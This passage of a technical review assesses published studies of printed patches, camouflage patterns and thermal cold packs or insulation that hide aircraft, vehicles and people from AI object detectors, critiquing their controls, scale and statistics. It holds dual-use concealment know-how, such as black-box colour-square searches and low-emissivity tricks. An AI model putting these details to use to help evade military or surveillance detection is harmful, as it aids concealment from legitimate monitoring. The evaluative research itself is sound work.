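The digital and physical tests measured different attacks. In the digital test, the pattern lay beside each aircraft, and AP fell to between 29% and 75% on the ten detectors tested. In the physical test, the model aircraft stood on the pattern, which surrounded them completely, so the near-total success there has no digital result to compare with. AP-PA's patch beside the aircraft was weaker on model aircraft than in image files. It cut YOLOv2's AP to 20.7% in the image files, but lowered the detector's mean confidence on the model aircraft only from 0.862 to 0.771.

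The control is also limited. Lian and colleagues put an AP-PA pattern of the same size in the same place and show that the detector still found the aircraft, which is good evidence that a large colourful sheet is not enough. But they show this in a picture rather than with scores for all 20 detectors, and they did not test random noise. These gaps matter because one of the 18 aircraft disappeared under both of the older patches on three of the four detectors in the conference paper, so it may have been easy to hide with almost any pattern.

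The researchers tested how smooth the pattern should be by varying the weight on total variation from 0 to 150 and photographing the results with the 18 models, using SSD as the detector. Fine detail was lost between printer and camera when the weight was too low, and the pattern became too simple to fool the detector when it was too high. They settled on 1.5 and left out the printability penalty, which suggests that the penalty is not essential, at least with an office laser printer at close range.

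### What a scale model preserves and what it loses

The aircraft models in the journal paper were built at 1:400 scale, so a 40 m aircraft becomes 10 cm long. Testing at this scale preserves the aircraft's outline and proportions, the pattern's size relative to the aircraft, and the camera's viewing angle. Because the patterns are printed and photographed, the test also includes colour errors and camera noise that a digital test leaves out. The detectors, trained on images of full-size aircraft, still recognised most of the unpatterned models with confidence above 0.8, which is reasonable evidence that the shapes were realistic enough.

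A camera 2 m above a 1:400 model has the same view as one 800 m above the real aircraft, but the light crosses 2 m of air instead of 800 m of haze. The number of pixels on the target depends on the camera as well as the distance. An image with a ground sample distance of 10 cm puts 400 pixels along a 40 m aircraft, and a photograph of the model matches it only if each pixel covers 0.25 mm. A photograph with 1,000 pixels along the model corresponds to a ground sample distance of 4 cm, far finer than the best commercial satellites' 30 cm or so. Neither contextual-attack paper names the camera or gives its distance, so readers can't work out which real sensor the test represents.

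The pattern changes most with scale. For the model, a sheet the size of the aircraft's bounding box is 10 cm across and fits on office paper. At full size it would be 40 m across and cover 1,600 m², minus the area the aircraft hides. It would have to be printed in sections, joined, and kept flat and clean despite wind, rain, tyres and fuel. Tabletop tests don't reproduce wrinkles, seams and glare at that size. The aircraft would also have to park in the right place, and would lose the protection when it taxied away.

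The researchers trained the pattern around a photograph of a model aircraft, so they optimised it to hide something that looked like the test objects. A painted metal aircraft in sunlight may look different enough to weaken the effect.

The number of trials is also small. Each combination of pattern and detector produced one score per aircraft, so every average rests on 18 objects photographed in similar conditions. Lian and colleagues also varied the lighting and viewing angle and report that every aircraft stayed hidden, but they show only a few pictures and do not say how many conditions they tried. In this report's terms, a scale-model test is stronger evidence than a simulated physical attack but weaker than a field demonstration.

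### Aircraft studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has refined the patterns more than the way they are tested. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a background pattern into two parts and optimises each against a different detector, so that the combined pattern would work against more models. This paper too tested its pattern in "proportionally scaled" scenes.

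Other researchers have tried to make background patterns more practical. Woo and Lee describe a 2025 attack by Li and colleagues (not the Li group that studied clutter in MSTAR) that searches for Pareto-efficient patterns, meaning that no smaller pattern would be as effective. This directly addresses the 1,600 m² problem. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, try to make the pattern less conspicuous, because people can easily see most existing ones. Adhikari and colleagues' results with a less colourful patch suggest that a less conspicuous pattern will also be less effective. *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* tests patches against a newer detector, YOLOv8, on MAR20, a public set of overhead images of military aircraft.

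*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) differs most from the other approaches because it replaces detailed patterns with several small squares of plain colour on each aircraft. Each square needs only a position and a colour, so the search has few variables. Plain squares also have no fine detail for the printer or camera to lose. The attack is black-box, using only the boxes and scores the detector returns.

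The search first slides a coloured square over the aircraft and records how much the detector's score changes at each position. These finite differences replace the gradient, which the attacker can't compute. The search then concentrates on the most sensitive regions and uses differential evolution, which combines candidate layouts into new ones and keeps those that lower the scores. When an image contains several aircraft, a new layout may hide one better but expose another. In that case, the algorithm copies over only the squares for the aircraft that are better hidden, and keeps the change if the total score does not rise.

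Guo and colleagues report better results than an earlier black-box patch attack on YOLOv3u, YOLOv5u and Faster R-CNN, and results competitive with strong white-box attacks. In their physical test, they put coloured paper squares on four alloy model aircraft and ran YOLOv5u on images from a camera fixed at one angle. The test shows that the squares can still work once made and photographed, but with so few models and one view, it gives little evidence of what happens when the aircraft or the camera moves. The search also requires repeated access to the detector's output, which the operator of a military system would have good reason to deny.

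### Full-size aircraft

None of these studies put an optimised pattern on or around a full-size aircraft, and apparently no one has publicly reported doing so. Field trials of patches against overhead detectors have used cars, which are easier to borrow and have roofs that a single large print can cover.

The closest thing to evidence from full-size aircraft involves tyres rather than an optimised pattern. From 2023, Russian forces laid tyres over the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave tyres on wings as an example of something that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft from above. Moore gave no detection rates and named no models,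 so we can't tell from these remarks how often the tyres worked.

Covering aircraft with tyres is relevant to printed patterns because the tyres hide a large part of the aircraft and change its colour and texture, much as a big noise patch does. Adhikari and colleagues' noise patch halved YOLOv2's average precision while covering far less of the aircraft than tyres do. An operator can test a detector for this weakness using only pictures of partly covered aircraft.

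Moore argued that users in the field should be able to label images of the new appearance and retrain the model themselves, because if retraining takes six months, the other side can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

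## Printed patterns that hide vehicles and people from aerial cameras

Researchers have tested full-size printed patterns outdoors on cars and people, but not on aircraft. The results for vehicles conflict. In 2021 one team cut a detector's confidence score for a car by as much as 80%, but in 2022 another found no video frame in which its patches worked as intended. Since then, researchers have mostly gone back to testing vehicle patterns with image files, simulators and scale models, though with better controls.

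### Three cars, two sites

Du and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on about 20,000 small overhead images of cars. They photographed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They optimised separate patches for each site on several hundred images of that site, using the loss already described for aircraft patches. The car-roof patch was an A0 sheet, 1.19 m by 0.84 m. The ground patch had three strips, each 3.2 m by 0.2 m, laid along three sides of a rectangle so that a driver could pull into it without altering the car.

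They first pasted the patches into images they had held back. The scores below are average objectness reduction rates, so 0.712 means that the cars' scores fell by 71.2% on average:

| Site and patch | Random pattern | Optimised | Optimised with simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | 0.290 | 0.712 | 0.602 |
| Street, ground strips | 0.220 | 0.814 | not tested |
| Car park, roof | 0.513 | 0.878 | 0.856 |

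The highest score was 0.878, in the car park, but optimisation added the least there. Random colours on the roof already cut objectness by 51%, and optimisation added 37 percentage points. On the street, optimisation added 42 points for the roof patch and 59 for the strips.

Outdoors they measured the objectness score ratio (OSR), where a lower value means a stronger attack:

| Site | Car | Conditions | Roof patch | Ground strips |
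|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Street | Grey | Parked, shade | 0.255 | |
| Street | Grey | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 | |
| Street | White | Parked, sun | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Street | White | Parked, shade | 0.197 | |
| Street | White | Moving, sun and shade | 0.286 | |
| Car park | Grey | Parked, sun | 0.509 | |
| Car park | White | Parked, sun | 0.746 | |
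| Car park | Blue | Parked, shade | 0.208 | |

The paper's text gives reductions of 25% to 85%, but the lowest ratio in its table, 0.197, is a reduction of 80%. The 85% may come from a single recording or be an error.

Roof patches worked much less well in the car park than on the street. For parked cars in the sun, the ratio rose from 0.251 on the street to 0.509 in the car park for the grey car, and from 0.285 to 0.746 for the white one, which was probably still detected at 0.746. The digital test had ranked the car park patch higher. The cause of the difference is unclear because the car park tests used both a different patch and a higher camera.

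Lighting made less difference on the street. The grey car's ratio was almost the same in sun and shade, and the white car's was somewhat lower in shade. Shade alone is therefore a little less likely to explain the strong result for the blue car. The patch kept most of its effect when the cars moved.

Du and colleagues' baseline for the street tests is weak. They recorded 4,699 frames there with patches and only 526 without, and those 526 had to cover two cars in several conditions. They also took no footage of a random pattern, a plain sheet or ordinary camouflage, so the study doesn't directly measure how much a camouflage net would have achieved. It does show in the field that printed sheets can sharply lower one detector's scores when the attacker knows the detector and has photographed the site beforehand.

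### Why the ground strips lost outdoors

In the image files the strips beat the roof patch, 0.814 to 0.712. Outdoors the order reversed for both cars that carried both types.

Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by disturbing what surrounds the car, such as road texture and shadow, and therefore depend on exact placement. A shift in viewpoint, a badly laid strip or a partly hidden edge would then spoil the effect, whereas a roof patch stays in the same place on the car however the camera moves. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to test by misplacing the strips in image files, but neither team reports doing so.

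The strip's width may also matter. The detector trained on images at 15 cm per pixel, and at that resolution a 20 cm strip is little more than one pixel wide. Slight blur in a photograph would mix the strip with the road on either side.

Random patterns were tested only digitally, but they provide a baseline for the outdoor results. On the white car, the printed strips reduced objectness by 25%, barely more than the 22% for random strips in the digital test, so their optimised pattern may have contributed almost nothing. On the same car in the same light, the printed roof patch reduced objectness by about 71%, which matches its digital result and is far above the 29% for a random roof pattern. This is indirect evidence that the optimised roof pattern still worked after printing. Testing a random sheet on the roof that day would have made the evidence stronger, because glare from real paper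 could also have reduced objectness.

The digital ranking was not very secure either. In Woo and Lee's new digital test, the strips were clearly the most effective when measured by objectness, but slightly less effective than the roof patch when measured by mean average precision (mAP).

Woo and Lee's outdoor results are the ones above, credited to Du and colleagues, so the reversal rests on one trial with two cars.

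### Simulated weather and smooth patterns

What Woo and Lee do add, in June 2026, is a fuller set of digital tests on the street images. To train patches for bad weather, they applied one of seven options at random to each patched image: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. They then tested all the patches in the same simulated weather:

| Patch layout | Measure | Random | Trained without weather | Trained with weather |
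|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | Objectness reduction | 34.8% | 64.1% | 54.4% |
| Roof | Remaining mAP | 16.5% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Three strips | Objectness reduction | 10.7% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
| Three strips | Remaining mAP | 18.0% | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Two side strips | Objectness reduction | 28.5% | 62.4% | 59.4% |
| Two side strips | Remaining mAP | 28.9% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

The patches trained with weather were less effective by objectness than those trained without it, even in the weather used for training. Du and colleagues had found the same in 2021. The weather-trained patches were slightly more effective by mAP, both in that weather and on clear images. Weather alone cut mAP on images without a patch from 56.2% to 34.2%.

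Woo and Lee think that each kind of weather favors a different pattern, and that fog and rain partly hide the pattern during training. Their simulated weather was also harsh. The darkening step multiplied lightness by a random factor between 0 and 1, so some training images must have been nearly black. Milder simulated weather might produce a different result. Neither team filmed in rain, snow or fog, so these results apply to weather effects added by image editing and provide little evidence about patches in real weather.

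In this test, a random roof pattern cut mAP on clear images from 56.2% to 20.0%, and an optimised one cut it to 6.0%. The random pattern alone therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the full loss. For the three strips, the share was about 60%. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the optimised patterns, which is right for objectness but wrong for mAP with these two layouts.

Woo and Lee also varied the weight on total variation, the penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, for the three strips:

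| Weight on smoothness | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness reduction | 33.2% | 80.8% | 79.4% | 72.5% | 53.5% | 47.2% |

They explain the poor result at zero penalty by saying that a patch needs some regularity to work in the physical world, but this test involved no printing. It is more likely that fine detail disappears when the software shrinks the pattern to fit the image, or that the optimiser performs poorly without the penalty.

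At the other end of the table, with a weight of 40, the strips were almost a single colour yet still reduced objectness by 47%, more than twice the 21% for random strips. Much of the effect may come from having the right colour on the ground next to the car. A plain coloured strip would therefore be a better control than a random one, and it would be easy to print.

These tests use random patterns as controls, and none uses ordinary camouflage. All the new results come from digital tests against the same kind of detector as in 2021.

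### A Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder outdoor test, in which the patches failed completely. Most of the team worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The researchers fixed printed patches 4 feet (1.2 m) square to the roof of a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone followed the Jeep around a desert property in California, mostly at 400 feet (122 m), and recorded 22 videos.

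The tests used four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three were trained further on satellite, aircraft or drone images. None was trained on images of the test site. No patch worked as intended against any of the four in any frame.

The team ruled out printing damage to the pattern, because close-up phone photographs of the printed patches did produce false detections. They also ruled out the desert scene as the problem, because the patches worked when pasted digitally into the desert images.

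The problem was probably scale. The satellite images had a resolution of 30 cm per pixel, so a patch 160 pixels wide would cover a square 48 m across on the ground. The team printed it 1.2 m across, 40 times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. During training, the team had varied the size of only one of the eight patches, between half and double its original size, which is far less than the 40-fold reduction in print. Du and colleagues had scaled their patch to its real size in the scene throughout.

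Du and colleagues trained their patches to lower objectness, while Hartnett and colleagues trained theirs to increase the detector's total error, which the optimiser did largely by creating false boxes on the patch. In Hartnett and colleagues' digital tests on the detector trained on drone images, the small patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.14. Average recall, which measures how many real vehicles the detector finds, only fell from 0.77 to 0.74, so the detector still found almost as many vehicles but produced many false alarms. The large patch suppressed real detections on the aircraft images, cutting recall from 0.62 to 0.01, while a random patch of the same size cut it only to 0.38.

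So this test does not contradict the one from 2021. It is good evidence that a patch optimised on whatever overhead images are available, without attention to scale, will fail on a real vehicle, but much weaker evidence that a careful attacker would fail. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one attack method and that some of their evaluations were qualitative. Given those limits, their conclusion that such attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors is too strong.

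*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a companion RAND report by much the same team (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues), argues that there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide things. That may well be true, but Hartnett and colleagues did not test ordinary camouflage or decoys in the desert trial, so it cannot settle the question.

### Decals in colours that a printer can produce

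In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues published the most carefully controlled study of printed vehicle patterns so far, most of it in simulation. They printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it to measure the printer's output. The printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than requested. The median colour error was 14.4 on a standard scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. A patch optimised as if every colour were printable will therefore come out in different colours from those intended.

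They then made two kinds of decal for a vehicle's roof, 2 m square. All the recorded settings were the same except that one optimiser could choose from an evenly spaced set of screen colours and the other only from colours the printer had produced. They optimised each three times. The test used 2,534 rendered images of three vehicles that the optimiser had not seen, and eleven models. Some of the models were detectors, while others were segmenters, which label every pixel as vehicle or background. The table gives the share of vehicles that each model found without a decal and failed to find with one, for a selection of the models:

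| Model | Type | Ordinary decal | Screen colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Segmenter | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmenter | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmenter | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| FCOS | Detector | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

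The ordinary decal is an unoptimised cargo marking of the same size. It is a better control than random noise because it resembles a marking a real truck might have, but it is not military camouflage.

Limiting the attacker to printable colours made the attack stronger against some segmenters and weaker against CLIPSeg and two of the detectors. Shrestha and colleagues tested eleven more decals and found that neither the number of colours nor their saturation explained the difference. The particular hues available mattered more, but they don't know why. The large DeepLabv3 figures need cautious interpretation because that model found the vehicle in only 27% of the images to begin with.

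The detector rows matter most to an assessor. Optimisation never raised the failure rate by more than about 2.5 percentage points, and the ordinary decal alone produced between a third and nearly nine-tenths of the total. This held even for RetinaNet, whose parameters the attacker knew.

That is far from the 2021 results, for several possible reasons. The decal had to work on many vehicles and fool a segmenter and a detector at once. It was optimised for views within 8° of vertical, but the test images included views up to 70° from vertical. In a separate experiment on SegFormer-B0, the team optimised a new patch for each of 24 images. With free choice of pixels, these patches erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, compared with 6.5% for a single patch that had to serve every vehicle. Du and colleagues took an intermediate approach, making one patch for each site and testing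 it there.

The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed with and without the decal from the same position. The camera's equivalent height was within the simulated range in 21 pairs of photographs. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 pairs, both with and without the decal.

No successes in 21 attempts does not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

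$$(1-p_{\max})^{21}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}=0.133$$

The simulated success rate for near-vertical views was 0.121, just under the bound. An attack with that success rate would fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time, so the test could not show whether printing had made the decal less effective.

The bound should also be higher than 13.3%, because the formula assumes the pairs are independent. The photographs came from only seven camera positions, which Shrestha and colleagues treat as the independent units elsewhere in their analysis. If these count as seven attempts, the same formula gives a bound of 35%. They also observed one success, but excluded it because it occurred at a closer range than the simulation covered.

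The attack was stronger against some segmenters than against any detector, but the physical test couldn't check those results because the segmenter outlined the model vehicle well enough to attack in only 5 of 24 clean photographs. The physical test compared each decal with a bare model and had no ordinary decal or camouflage as a control. It used only two scale-model vehicles, so it is weaker evidence than a field demonstration, and the paper warns against using the bound for full-size vehicles outdoors.

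They cite two earlier studies, the desert trial and Woo and Lee, as independent support for their negative result. Woo and Lee should not count, because its outdoor figures are the 2021 ones, in which the printed patches did lower the detector's scores.

### Patterns over the whole vehicle

A roof decal covers a small part of a car and disappears from view as the camera moves towards the horizon. An optimised pattern can instead cover the whole body except surfaces such as windows. Optimising the pattern requires a 3-D model of the vehicle, so that the software can render the pattern from many directions and adjust it to work on average across them.

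Du and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had tested such patterns only on toy cars or in simulators built on a video-game engine. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, describes a 2022 attack tested on a 3-D-printed vehicle.

In a simulator, experimenters can render exactly the same scene with the pattern, with plain paint and with ordinary camouflage, from hundreds of directions, whereas outdoors the light changes between recordings. But a simulator may overstate how well the pattern works, because the pattern was usually optimised with the same kind of rendering and because simulated paint is always exactly the colour the optimiser specified.

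A test on a scale-model car covers the printing, the fit around curved panels and the camera. At 1:24, a common scale for model cars, a 4.5 m car is 19 cm long, and a camera 2.5 m away has the same view as one 60 m from the real car. Like the tests on model aircraft, this test leaves out haze and the seams of a full-size print, and a model's gloss differs from a real car's.

The simulator tests only simulate physical attacks, and the tests on model vehicles are not field demonstrations either. The natural control would be the same model vehicle in a standard military paint scheme, because an owner willing to repaint a whole vehicle could use that scheme instead.

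### Printed clothing

People are harder to cover than cars because cloth folds and bodies bend. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) deal with this by rendering a moving 3-D person in the patterned clothing during optimisation. They vary pose, size, direction and light, estimating the light from the background image so that the figure matches it. The loss penalises any confident "person" box that overlaps the real person, and keeps the pattern close to a set of military colours and a chosen level of local contrast.

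In digital tests the pattern hid the person from Faster R-CNN, the detector it was optimised on, in 93.0% of cases. It worked about as well on some detectors not used in the optimisation (95.6% for Mask R-CNN) and much less well on others (40.3% for YOLOv3). When the team stopped varying the person's size during optimisation, the rate on Faster R-CNN fell to 59.0%.

Yan and colleagues then printed the pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed someone wearing them outdoors from a drone. This is a field demonstration, but it is hard to draw conclusions from. The paper gives the success rates only as a graph and mentions one wearer. Every frame without a detection counts as a success, including frames in which the detector would have missed the person anyway. They describe no control with plain clothes or ordinary camouflage. The lack of a camouflage control matters more, because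 they deliberately chose military colours, and an ordinary uniform in those colours might also have lowered the detection rate.

The optimiser rendered the person from 2° to 18° above the horizontal, which is almost a side view. At those angles, a drone 100 m away would be at most about 32 m above the target. A camera looking straight down would see mainly the head and shoulders, a view the optimisation did not include. According to the abstract, the clothing also reduces detection by people, but the paper supports this with a colour-similarity score (75.3%, compared with 64.2% without the colour term) and reports no test with observers.

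*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, has the better control and no physical test. It starts from a fixed palette of a few camouflage colours and scatters 256 coloured points over a square. Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular patches like those of military splinter camouflage. The optimiser may only move the points. To give it a usable gradient, the method blends the colours slightly at the borders:

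$$f(p)=\sum_i w_i(p)\,c_i,\qquad w_i(p)=\frac{e^{-\|p-s_i\|/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-\|p-s_k\|/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the position of point $i$, $c_i$ its colour and $w_i(p)$ its weight at pixel $p$. A small $\tau$ gives almost all the weight to the nearest point. The optimiser adjusts 512 numbers, compared with 196,608 if it could change each pixel of the same square freely.

The control was the same kind of pattern in the same colours, with the points left where they had fallen at random. This is closer to an ordinary-camouflage control than anything in the other studies. On rendered images of people, the detector YOLOv10 scored an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70 with the random version, depending on the palette, and 0.26 to 0.29 with the optimised version. The arrangement of the patches therefore had a large effect in addition to that of the colours. The patterns also worked against other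 YOLO versions, lowering average precision by 0.37 on average and by 0.18 for the most resistant model.

The pattern had to cover the clothes to be effective. A square patch made with the same method and pasted onto people in ordinary photographs lowered average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06 compared with a random pattern.

These tests were purely digital. The software filled the outline of the clothes with a flat pattern, without folds or shading. The people were large and near the middle of the image, as they rarely are in drone images. The comparison also leaves out camouflage that armies issue, such as the German Flecktarn pattern, which the paper proposes testing in future work.

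Printing may be the bigger obstacle. When the researchers kept an optimised arrangement but changed its palette, it lost nearly all its advantage over a random pattern. Changing a single colour had less effect, but in the worst case shown it still raised the detector's average precision by about 0.17. The printer that Shrestha and colleagues measured shifted every colour, which could weaken such a pattern considerably, as could fading and dirt.

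## Attacks on thermal infrared detectors

A physical attack on a thermal detector has to change a surface's temperature or emissivity. Most published tests measure whether a pedestrian can be hidden from a detector trained on street scenes, often with the camera less than 10 m away. Two studies put patterns on full-size road vehicles and filmed them. For military targets, studies have only edited recorded images.

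### Apparent temperature

For a grey surface, which has the same emissivity at every wavelength, a common approximation adds the radiation it emits to the radiation it reflects:

$$\text{signal}\;\propto\;\varepsilon T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\,T_{\text{sky}}^4$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, $T$ the surface's true temperature in kelvin, and $T_{\text{sky}}$ the temperature of an ideal radiator that would send down as much radiation as the sky does. The apparent temperature is the temperature at which an ideal radiator would produce the same signal:

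$$T_{\text{app}}=\left[\varepsilon T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\,T_{\text{sky}}^4\right]^{1/4}$$

For a surface at 300 K (27 °C) under a clear sky at 250 K, an emissivity of 0.95, typical of paint or cloth, gives a bracket of $7.89\times10^9$ and an apparent temperature of 298 K. Lowering the emissivity to 0.5 reduces the bracket to $6.00\times10^9$ and the apparent temperature to 278 K, so the surface looks 20 K colder although its true temperature hasn't changed.

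The effect depends on what the surface reflects. Under low cloud with an effective temperature of 285 K, the same change in emissivity lowers the apparent temperature only from 299 K to 293 K. Indoors, where the walls are about as warm as the surface, the change has almost no effect. A car door or a person's chest reflects more of the ground and nearby buildings than a roof does, so a cold sky lowers its apparent temperature less.

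The approximation sums radiation over all wavelengths, but cameras record only one band, usually long-wave (8 to 14 µm) or mid-wave (3 to 5 µm). Real emissivity changes with wavelength and viewing angle, and a clear sky is colder overhead than near the horizon. The approximation also ignores reflected sunlight and the air between target and camera. It holds the true temperature fixed, although a surface that radiates less heat tends to get warmer.

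Attackers can also exploit the camera's own processing. Many cameras stretch or compress the contrast of each image to suit the scene, so a very hot or cold object can change how everything else looks. The survey *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) describes an attack that exploited this processing in three commercial cameras and cut mean average precision for pedestrians by roughly 50%. Radar images scaled by their brightest pixel have a similar weakness.

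### Ways to change a thermal image

Small bulbs or heating film can add warm spots to a target. They need power, and their heat spreads through the material and blurs the edges of the pattern. Wind also carries some of the heat away. The heaters take time to warm up. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* (2025) describes a heated T-shirt whose pattern appears within 50 seconds.

Warm and cool packs need no power, but they only work for a limited time. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used cold packs that stay at about 24 °C for up to 10 hours. These packs look cold against clothing at 30 °C, but would look warm on a winter night, when the outside of a coat may be well below 24 °C.

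Insulation keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface, which settles near air temperature. The contrast between insulated and uninsulated areas therefore depends on the difference between body and air temperature, and it fades in hot weather.

Foil and other low-emissivity surfaces need no power, keep sharp edges and don't run down. *Infrared adversarial patch generation based on reinforcement learning* favours them because bulbs, insulators and hot or cold blocks are complex, expensive or short-lived. But the effect of low-emissivity surfaces varies with the sky and surroundings they reflect, and dirt or water on them raises their emissivity.

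Colour can also work indirectly, because dark surfaces absorb more sunlight. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, use this to make one printed board disturb both visible and thermal images. They estimate the board's temperature as

$$T_{\text{surface}}=\left(\frac{\alpha G}{\varepsilon\sigma}+T_{\text{air}}^4\right)^{1/4}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of sunlight absorbed, $G$ the solar power per square metre and $\sigma$ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. With 800 W/m² of sunlight, air at 25 °C and an emissivity of 0.95, the formula puts a black area ($\alpha=0.9$) at 109 °C and a white one ($\alpha=0.2$) at 50 °C. A real board would be much cooler, because the formula leaves out heat lost to moving air. If a light breeze removes an assumed 15 W/m² for each degree above air temperature, the two areas settle at about 58 °C and 33 °C. At 40 W/m² per degree, for a stronger wind, they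 settle at about 41 °C and 29 °C. The contrast between black and white falls from 59 °C to 25 °C and then 12 °C, and after dark the sun provides none.

### Early tests on people

In 2021, a board of small bulbs costing about $5 cut YOLOv3's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video, according to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*. A year later, a group at Tsinghua University made clothing that worked from several directions, using insulation in a pattern like a QR code. The clothing took seven people 15 days to make, according to a later paper by members of the group, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

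Researchers then tried warm and cold blocks worn on the body. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) reports a 100% success rate from every angle tested at 3.8 m, and from some angles at 7 m.

Success rates this high often depend on a high detection threshold. Many papers count an attack as successful if the detector's confidence score for the person falls below 0.6 or 0.7. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran one earlier attack in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* and found that it succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10% at 0.6. The attack had usually lowered the detector's confidence slightly without hiding the person.

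Yong and colleagues' own attack uses one piece of heat-blocking sheet with an optimised outline. A person carried it while walking towards the camera from 45 m to 15 m, and YOLOv3 missed the person in the following shares of images:

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

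An operator who lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would recover most of the missed detections but would also get more false alarms. The attack also weakened as the person approached. In separate tests at 20 m with a threshold of 0.5, it succeeded between 44% and 100% of the time, depending on motion, clothing and time of day, so the 31% figure does not apply to all conditions at that distance.

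These results lack a full control. Yong and colleagues photographed a second person without the sheet, whom the detector found consistently, but they don't give miss rates for that person at each distance. Detectors tend to give lower scores to people far from the camera anyway, which may account for some of the sheet's success at 35–45 m. Testing a plain sheet of the same area would have shown how much the outline mattered.

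### One cold pattern for everyone

Most earlier attacks optimised a new pattern for each image or person. In March 2026, Hu and colleagues published an attack that uses a single arrangement of curved cold patches for every wearer. An optimiser adjusted the curves and chose which patches to include, using only the detector's confidence scores. The researchers randomly stretched the pattern to imitate folds in clothing.

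For the physical test, they put cold packs inside a transparent raincoat and photographed the wearer with a thermal camera of 384 by 288 pixels. They ran YOLOv3 on 232 images with a threshold of 0.5:

| Distance | 4.8 m | 5.6 m | 6.0 m | 6.6 m | 7.2 m | 7.8 m | 8.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 23 | 31 | 37 | 33 | 37 | 34 | 37 |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 87.1% | 85.3% |

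The paper gives an overall success rate of 92.59%, but weighting each distance by its number of images gives about 95%. The percentages at the four longer distances also don't match the image counts. For example, 96.77% is 30 out of 31, but no whole number out of the 33 images gives that figure. Hu and colleagues measure success only among people the detector found before the attack. A photograph of someone already wearing the patches doesn't show whether the detector would have found them without the patches, so it is unclear how they decided which images to leave out.

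A bigger problem is that the paper reports no physical results for the raincoat alone or for cold packs in an unoptimised arrangement. A raincoat alone can block some body heat, and any set of large cold packs covers part of the warm outline that a detector relies on. In digital tests on street images, the same type of pattern succeeded only 62.4% of the time against YOLOv3. Physical attacks usually do worse than digital ones, so a physical success rate 30 points higher suggests that something else helped, such as the short distances or the raincoat.

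In the digital tests, choosing the best of many random patterns reached 55.4%, only seven points less than the full optimiser, so the search may have added fairly little. Making the patches as warm as possible instead of as cold as possible lowered the rate only to 51.6%. Much of the effect may therefore come from breaking up the body's outline with any strong contrast.

Hu and colleagues report their physical results by distance but not by viewing angle. The test is good evidence that someone wearing these packs can go undetected at close range, but it only weakly supports the claim that the optimised arrangement is the reason.

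### Clothing designed on a 3-D body

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a test with much better controls. They wrapped infrared photographs around 3-D models of a person and a coat. An optimiser then moved and turned small insulating squares on the model coat to lower the detector's score in renderings from all sides. Finally, the team fixed real aerogel squares inside a thin coat, where an ordinary camera can't see them.

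Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 m from the camera. Each wore ordinary clothing, a coat with randomly placed squares and the optimised coat in the same position. The team recorded 100 videos, half of them outdoors, and took 6,000 images from them. YOLOv9, with a threshold of 0.7, missed the wearer at these rates:

| Clothing | Digital test | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
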